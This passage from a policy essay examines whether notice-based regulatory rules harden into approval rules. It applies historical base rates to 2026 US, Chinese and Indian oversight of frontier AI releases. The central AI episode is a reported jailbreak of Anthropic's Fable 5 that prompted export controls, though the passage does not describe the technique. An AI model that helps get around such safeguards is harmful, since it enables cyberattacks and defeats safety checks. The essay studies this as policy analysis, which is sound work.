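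| US supplements | 1994: 75-day wait | 32+ | Ephedra | – | Tried, through guidance | Opposed | Unchanged |
| US food ingredients | 1958: no filing needed | 68+ | Tara flour | Requested in 2026 | Yes, by proposing a duty to notify | Supported the exemption | Unchanged so far |
| US securities | 1933: 20-day wait | 93+ | Accounting frauds, 2008 crisis | Yes, in 1933 | Yes, through staff questions | – | Unchanged |
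| US mergers | 1976: 30-day wait | 50+ | None | – | Yes, through second requests | – | Fewer deals covered |
| EU data processing | 1995: notice | 23 | Snowden disclosures | – | – | Disliked the cost | Mostly abolished |

Some of these entries are judgment calls. Pesticides count as notice because a company could insist on registration. Food ingredients never had a duty to notify, and it was never clear what a crop developer could do if officials didn't answer.

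### Disasters need someone to use them

The usual explanation is that Congress acts in response to deaths. Undark's *How Tragedy Changed the FDA* (2026) explains American drug law this way, and describes the 1962 requirement to prove effectiveness as "born from tragedy". Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, called this kind of account "commonplace" among scholars of regulation. In the version they quote, a dramatic event causes a public outcry that pushes politicians to act. They complained that hardly anyone had tested this account, and asked why some tragedies produce laws while others don't.

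Thalidomide fits the account well, but the other three escalations don't. *Silent Spring* was a book, the chemicals law had no single trigger, and the device law followed eight years of critical reports. Meanwhile, regulators received reports of about 155 deaths among ephedra users, more than the 105 people Elixir Sulfanilamide killed, and the supplement notice rule didn't change. (Reports don't prove that ephedra caused each death, so the comparison is rough.)

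Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) found similar exceptions in *Recalibrating risk*, the concluding chapter of *Policy Shock*, a book on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes. They suggest that Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy and American mass shootings led to no significant regulatory change, while the federal Acid Rain Program of 1990 was adopted without a crisis. The book's summary describes responses ranging from "cosmetically masking inaction" to tighter standards. But its editors mostly chose crises that had led to some change, so the book is better evidence of how governments respond than of how often they do.

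What makes a response significant? Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, lists several factors:

- how much the government had already invested in reforms that had stalled;
- how severe the harm was, and whether there were clear villains and victims;
- whether people thought the same thing could happen to them;
- whether someone offered a persuasive account of the crisis;
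- whether similar events kept happening.

According to Asterisk, newspapers gave the Elixir deaths limited coverage at first because most of the victims were African-American men. Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy* disputes that description of the victims, noting that the drug was sold nationally and marketed as especially suitable for children. In both accounts, attention grew after the Department of Agriculture publicized the death of a young white girl. Officials then argued for a "governmental licensing system".

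Even so, the public outcry may have been smaller than is usually claimed. Five months after the 1938 act passed, Cavers, who had helped draft the original bill, suspected that only a small fraction of the public knew about it. Consumer organizations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to the bill. In five years, *The New York Times* seems to have mentioned the bill on its front page only once, in a story about a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Cavers also thought there had seldom been reason to doubt that some law would pass. On this evidence, the main effect of the deaths was to add a check on new drugs to a law that would probably have passed anyway.

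A disaster is also a poor guide to what the new law will contain. In an article excerpted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, Charles Hooper and David Henderson argue that the 1962 law would have done "little or nothing" to prevent the thalidomide disaster. They overstate this for the United States, where the law's controls on trials would have made it harder for Merrell to hand out millions of pills. But their criticism is fair when applied to the requirement to prove effectiveness, which Congress passed at the same time.

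### The ratchet explains why rules last

Robert Higgs, an economic historian, offered a longer-term explanation in the 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan*. As Higgs summarizes it in *Government Growth*, government expands quickly during wars and depressions, then shrinks, but not to its earlier size. Emergency powers survive in statutes and court rulings, and people who lived through the crisis come to accept a larger role for government. Government is therefore already larger when the next crisis begins. The Independent Institute applies this "ratchet" to the FDA, which it says has gained authority from a series of crises, real or imagined.

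The four escalations are compatible with Higgs's ratchet, which allows for a partial retreat. Congress never restored the old default for drugs, pesticides or chemicals, though it did let companies sell most low-risk devices without a notice.

The idea is less helpful for predicting which notice rules will escalate, because a law that is hard to repeal can also be hard to tighten. Higgs lists the Securities and Exchange Commission among the institutions that the New Deal left behind. The commission has lasted, and so has the rule that it must not judge whether a share is a good investment.

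Broader evidence gives the ratchet little support. *Crises and Government* (Young and Bologna, 2016) compared government size and regulation before and after economic crises in 70 countries from 1966 to 2010. Most of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant, and inflation and currency crises were followed by less regulation over ten years. But the study covered economic crises rather than poisonings or product failures, and national measures of regulation are too coarse to detect a change from a 90-day wait to required approval. It is therefore stronger evidence against a general ratchet than against one in drug law.

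### Stretching can replace a new law

Perhaps agencies turn notice into approval themselves, and legislators only ratify the result. This explanation fits drugs best. By 1960, FDA reviewers were already making companies refile until they had answered the agency's questions. According to the Reason Foundation, the FDA began in the 1950s to require advance approval of package inserts and even of marketing brochures for doctors. The FDA also made companies go through a new approval process, with clinical trials, to sell lower doses of drugs it had already accepted.

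Elsewhere, agencies have stretched the law without turning notice into approval. The FDA stretched the device law to let more products through, and a court stopped EPA's voluntary testing agreements. For decades, securities and antitrust officials have got companies to wait longer than the basic period, but neither system has come to require approval by law.

Informal delay may make a new law less necessary. If companies already answer officials' questions before selling shares or closing a merger, officials gain little from a formal power to refuse. They would gain more if companies often ignored them. So when a regulator asks for more than the statute requires, its requests may lead to a formal approval requirement or make one unnecessary.

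Agencies and their allies can still influence the outcome by having a proposal ready. Before each of the four escalations, someone had worked out at least part of the new rule. But in 1933 Congress had a draft that would have let officials reject unsound businesses, and it chose disclosure instead. Having a draft ready is probably necessary for quick action, but it clearly isn't enough.

### When industry wants a stricter law

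Companies sometimes support stricter rules. Large firms may want to burden smaller competitors, or a whole industry may want one national rule or more public trust. When rules end up serving the firms they are meant to control, scholars call it regulatory capture.

The chemicals law is the clearest case. State restrictions and European data rules gave the industry reasons to endorse reform in 2009, so reform didn't require a new disaster, though it still took another seven years.

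Industry used concessions to limit reform in the 1938 drug law. Cavers thought opponents could have blocked the bill but feared that doing so would hurt their sales, which depended on goodwill built up by years of advertising. Customers might have concluded that the industry couldn't survive regulation. The opponents therefore tried to narrow the bill while persuading the public that an acceptable law had passed. An industry that wants public trust can end up supporting a light rule as a substitute for a heavy one.

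The drug and chemical cases suggest two routes from notice to approval. A scandal can overcome industry's opposition within months, as in 1962. Without one, reformers may have to wait until industry sees an advantage in a new law. The supplement industry remained opposed after ephedra, and the FDA's ban removed the most controversial product, so neither route was open to reformers. This pattern is plausible but rests on very few cases, and the table does not establish industry's position for pesticides and devices.

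### Weak powers after sale

Approval looks more attractive when an agency can't deal with a dangerous product once it's on the market. Officials had trouble doing that before each of the four escalations. They had to prove that a drug was unsafe or a pesticide unlawful. A court had struck down most of the EPA's asbestos ban, and the FDA heard about very few of the injuries that devices caused in hospitals.

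Securities and antitrust officials, by contrast, can stop a misleading share offering or sue before a merger closes, and neither notification duty has turned into an approval requirement. When Europe abolished most notices for data processing, it gave national authorities the power to ban processing and impose large fines. Strong powers to intervene later seem to make an upfront check less necessary.

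This condition separates the notice rules that became approval rules from those that didn't better than any other in the table, but there are two problems with it. The FDA took almost seven years to get from its first proposed limits on ephedra to a ban, yet the supplement rule stayed a notice rule. And the 1962, 1990 and 2016 laws that switched the default from notice to approval also made it easier to act against products already on sale, so approval wasn't the only remedy Congress had left.

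An approval power also has advantages that even a strong recall power lacks. In *Reputation and Power*, Carpenter (2007) argues that the FDA's veto gives it great influence over research, advertising and medical practice, even though it has fewer resources than most agencies. Companies have to bring it the evidence, so it doesn't have to search for dangerous products itself. But approval didn't solve every problem that arose once drugs were on sale. *Pockets of Weakness in Strong Institutions*, a study of how the FDA regulated psychiatric drugs on the market from 1938 to 1982, quotes a regulatory official who doubted in 1978 that even aggressive regulation would do much to change how doctors behaved.

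### From three out of three to four out of eleven

How often a notice rule escalates depends heavily on which rules one counts. The American rules for drugs, devices and industrial chemicals all escalated. Adding the six regimes that lasted or became lighter (supplements, food ingredients, securities, mergers, data processing and modified crops) lowers the share to three in nine, or 33 percent. Including pesticides and European chemicals as well makes it four in eleven, or 36 percent.

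These shares count only rules that changed what happens when the regulator doesn't respond, so they leave out partial hardening. Of the eleven cases, three (27 percent) moved to approval: drugs, pesticides and American chemicals. Another three hardened in part. Medical devices kept a test of similarity to earlier devices, European chemicals needed more data but kept the same default, and some modified crops needed permits again. The other five (45 percent) didn't harden.

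With so few cases, a margin of error is essential. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, recommend the Wilson interval as one of two good methods for small samples. If $p$ is the observed share, $n$ is the number of cases and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval, its limits are

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

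For four cases in eleven, this comes to (0.538 ± 0.334) / 1.349, or about 15 to 65 percent. The other intervals are just as wide:

- drugs, devices and chemicals only (3 of 3): 44 to 100 percent;
- moved to approval (3 of 11): 10 to 57 percent;
- hardened fully or in part (6 of 11): 28 to 79 percent.

Even these ranges are too narrow, because the formula assumes that the cases are independent and were drawn at random. They weren't drawn at random, and they aren't independent, since the FDA runs four of the eleven regimes and Congress passed three of the starting rules in 1976.

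### Famous cases are famous because they escalated

People who warn that notice will escalate into approval usually start with drugs, because the history is dramatic and well documented. Much of the drama comes from the escalation itself, and far fewer people would write about the 60-day rule today if Congress had left it alone in 1962.

Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, shows how this kind of choice can mislead. Scholars had noticed that the governments of five fast-growing economies (Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico) all kept tight control of labour, and many concluded that repressing workers helped growth. Geddes scored a much larger group of developing countries for repression and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. Within East Asia, repression accounted statistically for 56 percent of the variation in growth. Across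 the larger group, which included many slow-growing countries that also repressed workers, the figure was 7 percent and the relationship was slightly negative.

Studying only the notice rules that turned into approval inflates the share that escalate and makes common conditions look like causes. Someone who studied only drugs and devices would find harmed patients and agencies stretching their powers, and might conclude that these turn notice into approval. But supplements had reports of deaths, and securities officials had informal influence, and notice did not turn into approval in either case.

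The longer list has its own bias, because several of the rules that stayed notice-only were included to provide a contrast. Many other notice rules must have caused so little trouble that no one has written their history. Counting them would probably lower the share that turned into approval. Carpenter observes that very few government agencies can keep products off a market, which would be surprising if most notice rules ended in approval.

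The surviving record is also more complete for the four escalated rules than for the other seven. In the columns on draft bills, agency stretching and industry's position, a quarter of the cells are open for the four, compared with just over half for the seven. Historians tend to reconstruct how a law passed and have less reason to describe a bill that died in committee.

People can also reasonably disagree about which rules belong in the comparison. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, finds that debates about bias sometimes stall over this question. If only rules for physical products count, four of eight escalated (50 percent, with an interval of 22 to 78 percent). None of the three rules on securities, mergers and data processing did. Someone worried about a product that could injure people has a good reason to prefer the 50 percent figure, though eight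 cases are too few to show whether physical danger made the difference.

### What a forecast could claim

Before all four escalations, officials had weak powers over products already on sale, and someone had already worked out at least part of a stricter rule. Scandals, stretched powers and demands for a tougher law were common before escalation, but they were also common where notification rules survived. Escalation sometimes went ahead despite industry opposition, and it wasn't quick even when industry supported it.

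How long the rules lasted is a little more useful for forecasting. The eleven rules lasted about 436 years in total before they changed, ended or reached the present. Four escalations in that time is about 0.9 percent a year for each rule, or roughly a 9 percent chance over a decade if the risk stays constant. Leaving out securities and food ingredients, the two rules that have lasted longest, raises the ten-year figure to about 14 percent.

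But the risk probably isn't constant over time. None of the eleven rules changed its default in its first ten years, and the fastest change, for devices, took 14 years. With zero cases in eleven, the interval for the chance of a change within ten years is 0 to 26 percent, so one would be unusual by this record but far from impossible. These figures cover only changes in law, not waits that officials lengthened in practice.

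On a cautious forecast, a new notice rule is therefore more likely than not to keep its default for its first decade, and over several decades it is about as likely to harden partially as to become an approval requirement. Weak powers after sale and a ready alternative are reasons to raise the estimated chance of an approval requirement, but eleven cases are too few to show by how much.

Predicting the year would be much harder. Kefauver's drug bill was stalled in June 1962, but a version of it was law four months later. A forecaster who read the asbestos ruling in 1991 could have seen that the chemicals law wasn't working and correctly predicted a stricter one, but the stricter law didn't pass for another 25 years.

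## Has a notice rule for AI already become a permission rule?

On June 2, 2026, President Trump created a voluntary programme under which developers could show frontier AI models to the government before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let foreigners use two of its newest models. The licence requirement came from export-control law, and the notice programme hadn't started yet, which makes it doubtful that the programme led to the requirement. If it did, notice turned into permission far faster than in any of the older histories, where the quickest change took 14 years.

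The argument that the notice rule has become a permission rule rests more on what happened afterwards. No American law requires developers to wait for official approval. But they have now seen what the government can do to a model it objects to, so they have good reason to treat the voluntary programme as compulsory.

### What the June order offered

The White House influenced releases before it had a programme. In the spring it asked Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report discussed in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Officials had no specific power to require this. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department announced agreements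 in early May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The government already had similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

Trump's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), printed in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to design a more regular process. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer could ask whether its model was covered. It could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier outline proposed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

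This programme is weaker than ordinary advance notice because the developer doesn't have to file. If it does file and hears nothing, it may release the model. Officials who want to stop the release need authority from another law. The law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) explained that the programme relies on incentives to take part and doesn't make release depend on approval.

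The order's disclaimer of licensing covers only the section on frontier models, providing that nothing "in this section" authorizes a mandatory licence. A later section preserves any power that an agency already has by law, so Trump ruled out licensing under the new programme but not under older statutes. A company also couldn't sue to enforce the disclaimer, because another clause prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court.

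### Eighteen days under a licence requirement

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company tested Fable's safeguards with the American and British governments, among others, in the weeks before the launch. So officials had seen the safeguards before release, even though the new programme wasn't running.

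Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way around some of those safeguards, and the government learned of their report. Officials first asked Anthropic to hold the models back, but the company refused. On the evening of Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary.

The letter required Anthropic to apply for a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, "until further notice". It threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no basis for the restrictions, according to News Times (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account. The restrictions also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

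For foreign users, this was a licensing rule in the strict sense. Anthropic couldn't give them access if the department stayed silent, and it had to persuade the department to change its mind without knowing what evidence would be enough. The law still allowed American citizens to use the models, but they lost access along with everyone else.

The department eased its controls in two stages. On June 26 it allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to an approved list of more than 100 American companies and agencies. In the letter, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day.

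Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick's conditions required Anthropic to look for security risks and address them, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these models and future ones. The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised officials early access to any model that materially advanced capabilities relevant to national security, so that they could test it before broad release. Unlike other developers, Anthropic could no longer decline to show the government such a model without breaking a promise.

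### Is using a chatbot an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a single company that a particular export now needs a licence, which takes effect without public rulemaking. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies hadn't reviewed this letter and hadn't needed to (S&P Global, 2026). The bureau had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the government had never before used export controls to cut off access to an AI model.

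The department's legal argument was strongest for the model's weights. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, and giving a foreign engineer a copy of the weights would hand over the technology itself. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, since they send questions over the internet and get answers back.

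Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that this exchange counts as an export. In 2016 the bureau wrote that merely having potential access to technology isn't a release, because such access doesn't reveal how the technology works. The bureau has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Its rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, although a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

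The government could reply that people can copy a model's abilities by asking it enough questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay argues that this reply is weak because people can also reverse-engineer object code, which the rules still exempt.

Before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein, a law professor, suggested a different argument the government could make. Export rules define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might be controlled. The letter, however, restricted the models rather than particular answers. It also cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in a few countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but did not explain which of those uses the models made possible or why the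 ban also covered citizens of every other country.

Congress had some doubts about the law's scope before any of this happened. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely, which would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered them. On June 18 a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) called the action "a significant new application of export control authorities".

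Courts may never settle the question. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, but the department lifted the controls a week later. The 2018 export-control statute also exempts decisions made under it from most of the usual rules on court review of agencies. The Fable licence rested on a disputed reading of a statute, and a company that objected had limited means of challenging it, so the licence lacked the secure legal footing that Biber and Ruhl expect of a permit.

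### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

The government's case rests on the danger of cyberattacks. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argued that a trusted partner had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work. On this account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only when the company refused. Kessler denied that the decision was "based on a phone call" and told the House committee that the decision followed the government's own evaluation of the risk.

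Anthropic replied that the technique had uncovered only a few minor, known vulnerabilities. When it later tested other models on the same material, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the one demonstration of an attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic also argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling a model over one narrow example would "essentially halt" new releases if officials applied the same standard across the industry.

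Anthropic has given far more evidence for its account, though it also has the most to gain. Its tests are good evidence against the claim that this jailbreak gave attackers something new. They can't rule out that someone could have extended the technique, and the government hasn't published the evaluation that might show this. Less than three weeks after declining to withdraw the model, Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but the filter blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

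Politics makes the decision harder to read as a safety judgment. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to allow some military uses of its models. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, celebrated the export controls. The government reportedly had no plans to apply them to other models with similar abilities. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, in the newsletter Transformer, accepted that dangerous models probably need government oversight but called this version arbitrary, because it came after release and followed no agreed threshold.

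Ball reached a similar conclusion in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, published four days after the order. He compared it with an imaginary country that has drug companies but no FDA. The government there insists that showing it a new drug is voluntary, then bans one indefinitely when a few patients end up in hospital. Ball's point was that the real FDA needs legal grounds to refuse a drug, and must give written reasons and allow appeals. In Ball's view, AI developers now needed "an explicit green light" without having any of those protections. (Ball announced in June that he was joining OpenAI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, so he has an interest in the rules for developers.)

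Anthropic's statement of June 12 supported giving the government the power to stop releases, as long as that power was part of a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power days before the letter arrived. Anthropic and Ball disagree with the administration mainly about who should make the rules and what should limit the officials who apply them.

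### OpenAI waits thirteen days

On June 26, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the request of the White House's cyber and science offices. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a memo to staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis".

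OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default", but that it had agreed because it thought this was the best route to a broad release within weeks. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the company had a green light, and the models went on general sale on July 9.

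A White House official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. This was legally correct, because no statute, order or letter stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 on June 26.

Still, this looks like informal approval. OpenAI waited, said the government had asked it to, and plainly would have preferred not to. It had also just seen a rival refuse a similar request and lose both of its best models. If officials had stopped replying, OpenAI could have launched anyway, but it would have risked a letter like Anthropic's. In practice it had to satisfy the officials, and nobody outside the talks knew what that would take.

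### A framework that outsiders can't read

The 60-day period in the June order ended on August 1. Three days later, officials showed a framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, but the White House didn't plan to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called this "baffling" in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but smaller labs were unhappy about the secrecy.

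Public knowledge of the framework comes mostly from leaks. According to Axios' *Scoop*, it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. A mix of officials carries out the review, rather than a single office.

The framework also limits how many of a company's employees can use a model during the 30-day review, and requires detailed logs of who does. This burdens participating developers, because they use new models in their own research. None of the state laws restricts a developer's internal use of its model in this way. Companies have an incentive to submit a model as late as possible, and officials reportedly encouraged them to share versions close to release.

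Because the framework is secret, outsiders also can't apply the three questions to it. A published rule would show what a developer may do on day 31 if it has heard nothing. Under the June order, it may go ahead. The companies at the August meeting may know whether officials expect them to go ahead, but a developer that wasn't invited can't check.

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed an accord at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its main elements as internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company would hire an independent auditor to check its controls and set up a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press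 ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

These commitments are closer to Illinois's audits than to licensing because they concern how a company runs itself, and none of them requires the company to wait for an official's decision before a release. But the text also says it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time, which leaves room for Congress to act.

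Releases since June don't show whether developers need permission. Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in July. On September 1, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported. Anthropic had restricted Mythos before any official asked it to, so the limited release isn't a sign of government control. If a developer released a covered model without showing it to officials first and suffered no consequences, that would be better evidence that developers don't need permission.

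### Did the notice programme lead to the order?

The programme had no legal role in the order against Anthropic. The Commerce Department relied on a 2018 statute and regulations already in force, and could have sent the same letter even if Trump had never signed the June order. The programme didn't supply the information either, because it wasn't due to exist until August and the warning came from Amazon's researchers.

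The two events probably had a common cause. From April, officials worried that models like Mythos could help people attack computer systems. That worry explains the request to limit Mythos, the testing agreements, the June order and the letter to Anthropic. It would probably have led officials to intervene in some way over Fable even without a voluntary programme.

Ball would give the June order a larger role. Writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, he recalled arguing when Trump signed it that it really created an involuntary licensing regime. His argument carries more weight because he made it before the events that seemed to confirm it. On this view, the order signaled that officials expected to see powerful models first, despite the disclaimer. But the White House's request about Mythos had already sent much the same signal, and Ball had used the word "licensing" then as well.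 Developers could have guessed most of what they learned from the order in May.

The programme is more likely to have influenced the GPT-5.6 launch. OpenAI previewed its plans to officials, who asked for limits while they were designing the framework. The company linked its cooperation to that work. Someone who fears that notice leads to permission could fairly say that the government asked OpenAI to wait because OpenAI had told it what was coming. But OpenAI was sharing models with the government before June, and the threat of export controls could explain its cooperation just as well.

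The clearest influence ran from the export controls to the notice programme. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next lab come forward voluntarily. Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the route in the June order. The White House had described the framework's main idea as optional a week earlier, but Kessler was presenting it as the way to avoid export controls.

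This reverses the sequence in American drug, device and chemical law. The government first used a power to stop a model, and that made it hard for developers to refuse to give voluntary notice. The June order came before the action against Fable but did not cause it. The order may have contributed to the limits on GPT-5.6.

### A reporting duty that lasted less than fifteen months

Trump had already ended a compulsory programme before his own began. President Biden had created the compulsory programme on October 30, 2023, by signing *Executive Order 14110* (2023). The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on mobilizing industry, to make companies tell the Commerce Department about any plans to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³. Companies also had to report how they protected the model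 weights and what their safety tests had found.

A company that filed and heard nothing back could continue training and then release the model. Its filing had to be truthful, but it didn't have to show that the model was safe. The order gave the department no new power to stop the company.

In September 2024 the department proposed making this a regular duty, with quarterly reports covering plans for the next six months. It never finished the rule. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. The law firm Linklaters saw the revocation as a sign that he wanted a lighter approach to AI regulation.

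The duty ended because of an election, not an accident or court ruling. The Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order, and the party won. This happened before anyone could see whether reporting on training runs would grow into licensing, as some had predicted. California later used the duty's figure of 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model.

### China's filing became a condition of launch

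China has moved furthest from notice towards permission. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion or mobilize people have had to file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. They file within ten working days of starting the service, so the product is already running when they file. The regulator then has 30 working days to register a complete filing.

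OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Chinese companies rushed to build their own chatbots. In April 2023 the regulator published draft rules that required a security assessment before a company offered generative AI to the public. The final version, in force since August 15, 2023, still required an assessment and a filing for services that could influence public opinion, but it dropped the explicit wording that required the assessment before launch.

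In practice, the regulator has been stricter than the text. It set up a separate filing for generative AI, which provincial officials review before the national regulator does. Companies wait for both reviews to finish before opening a chatbot to the public. Baidu's Ernie Bot, for example, was available only to limited groups until the end of August 2023, when it and several rivals got approval. The procedure is still called a filing, but a Chinese company that hears nothing has to keep waiting.

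China has also published the standard a model must meet. Under technical requirements issued in February 2024, at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions it is supposed to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it is supposed to answer. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing. Another 105 apps, built on models that had already been through the filing, used a simpler registration. This resembles clearing a new product by comparing it with one already on the market.

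China escalated by adding a stricter rule for a new product, while the filing for recommendation algorithms remained a notice. The idea wasn't new to the regulator, since China had required security assessments for some online services since 2018. The arrival of a popular technology, rather than a disaster, prompted the stricter rule. The assessment is also largely about political content, in a country that already controlled what people could publish online. China is therefore a poor guide to what would happen under a government that mainly wants to know whether a model can help with a cyberattack.

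### India asked for permission and changed its mind

India required permission without first requiring notice. In February 2024, users shared an answer from Google's Gemini chatbot on whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and a minister complained that the answer broke Indian law. On March 1, the electronics and information technology ministry issued an advisory to online platforms under which anyone offering an "under-testing" or unreliable AI model to Indian users needed the government's explicit permission and had to label the model as fallible.

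The advisory didn't specify how to apply, how long the government would take or what a company had to prove. Taken literally, it meant that a platform couldn't launch if the government didn't reply. Investors and founders protested that this would cripple small companies. Within days the minister said it was meant for large platforms, not startups. On March 15 the ministry replaced it with a new advisory that kept the labeling requirement and dropped the need for permission.

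The ministry issued the first advisory without a new law or regulation, so it was never certain that the advisory bound anyone. This also let the ministry write and abandon it quickly. Unlike American drug companies in 1962, the AI industry faced no public outcry over injured people, only a chatbot's politically embarrassing answer.

### Rules that change without a vote

| Rule | If the authority says nothing | Who must prove what | Standard of proof |
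|---|---|---|---|
| US reporting on training runs, 2023–2025 | The company may train and release | The government must justify any block under another law | None in the order |
| US voluntary programme, June 2026 | The company may release | The government must justify any block under another law | None in the order |
| US export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Anthropic may not give foreigners access | Anthropic must satisfy the Commerce Department | Unstated |
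| GPT-5.6, June–July 2026 | OpenAI may release by law, but waited | OpenAI had to satisfy officials in practice | Unstated |
| China, algorithm filing, 2022 | The service keeps running | The company must file accurate details | Complete paperwork |
| China, generative AI filing, 2023 | The company must wait in practice | The company must show that its model passes the assessment | Published test scores since 2024 |
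| India, March 1–15, 2024 | The platform must wait, if the advisory was binding | The platform, though the advisory didn't say what | Unstated |

These rules changed much faster than the older ones, with some becoming stricter and others looser. Biden's notification duty lasted less than 15 months. China added its stricter filing requirement 17 months after the first one took effect, and India reversed itself in two weeks. Presidents, ministries and regulators made these changes without a legislative vote, as American officials did when they rewrote the rules for modified crops. Most of the older notice rules were in statutes, which take years to change.

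Secrecy mattered as well as speed. Companies in China could read the test their models had to pass, and Indian founders could read the advisory they were protesting. American developers got a private letter in June and a private framework in August. Even if the United States has no permission rule today, a developer who wasn't included can't be sure of that and may wait anyway.

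## How far do these histories apply to frontier AI?

The FDA approves a particular drug for stated uses after the company has tested it by methods that doctors accept. A frontier AI model changes after release and has many uses, and there is no agreed way to test its safety. These differences make an approval system harder to run, but they do less to prevent notification from turning into licensing, because a government can require permission before it has worked out how to judge applications. India's technology ministry did this in 2024, and the US Commerce Department did it in June 2026.

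| Feature of frontier AI | Closest older case | More escalation? | More workable approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers update models after release | Design changes to approved devices | Little effect | No, unless minor updates are exempt |
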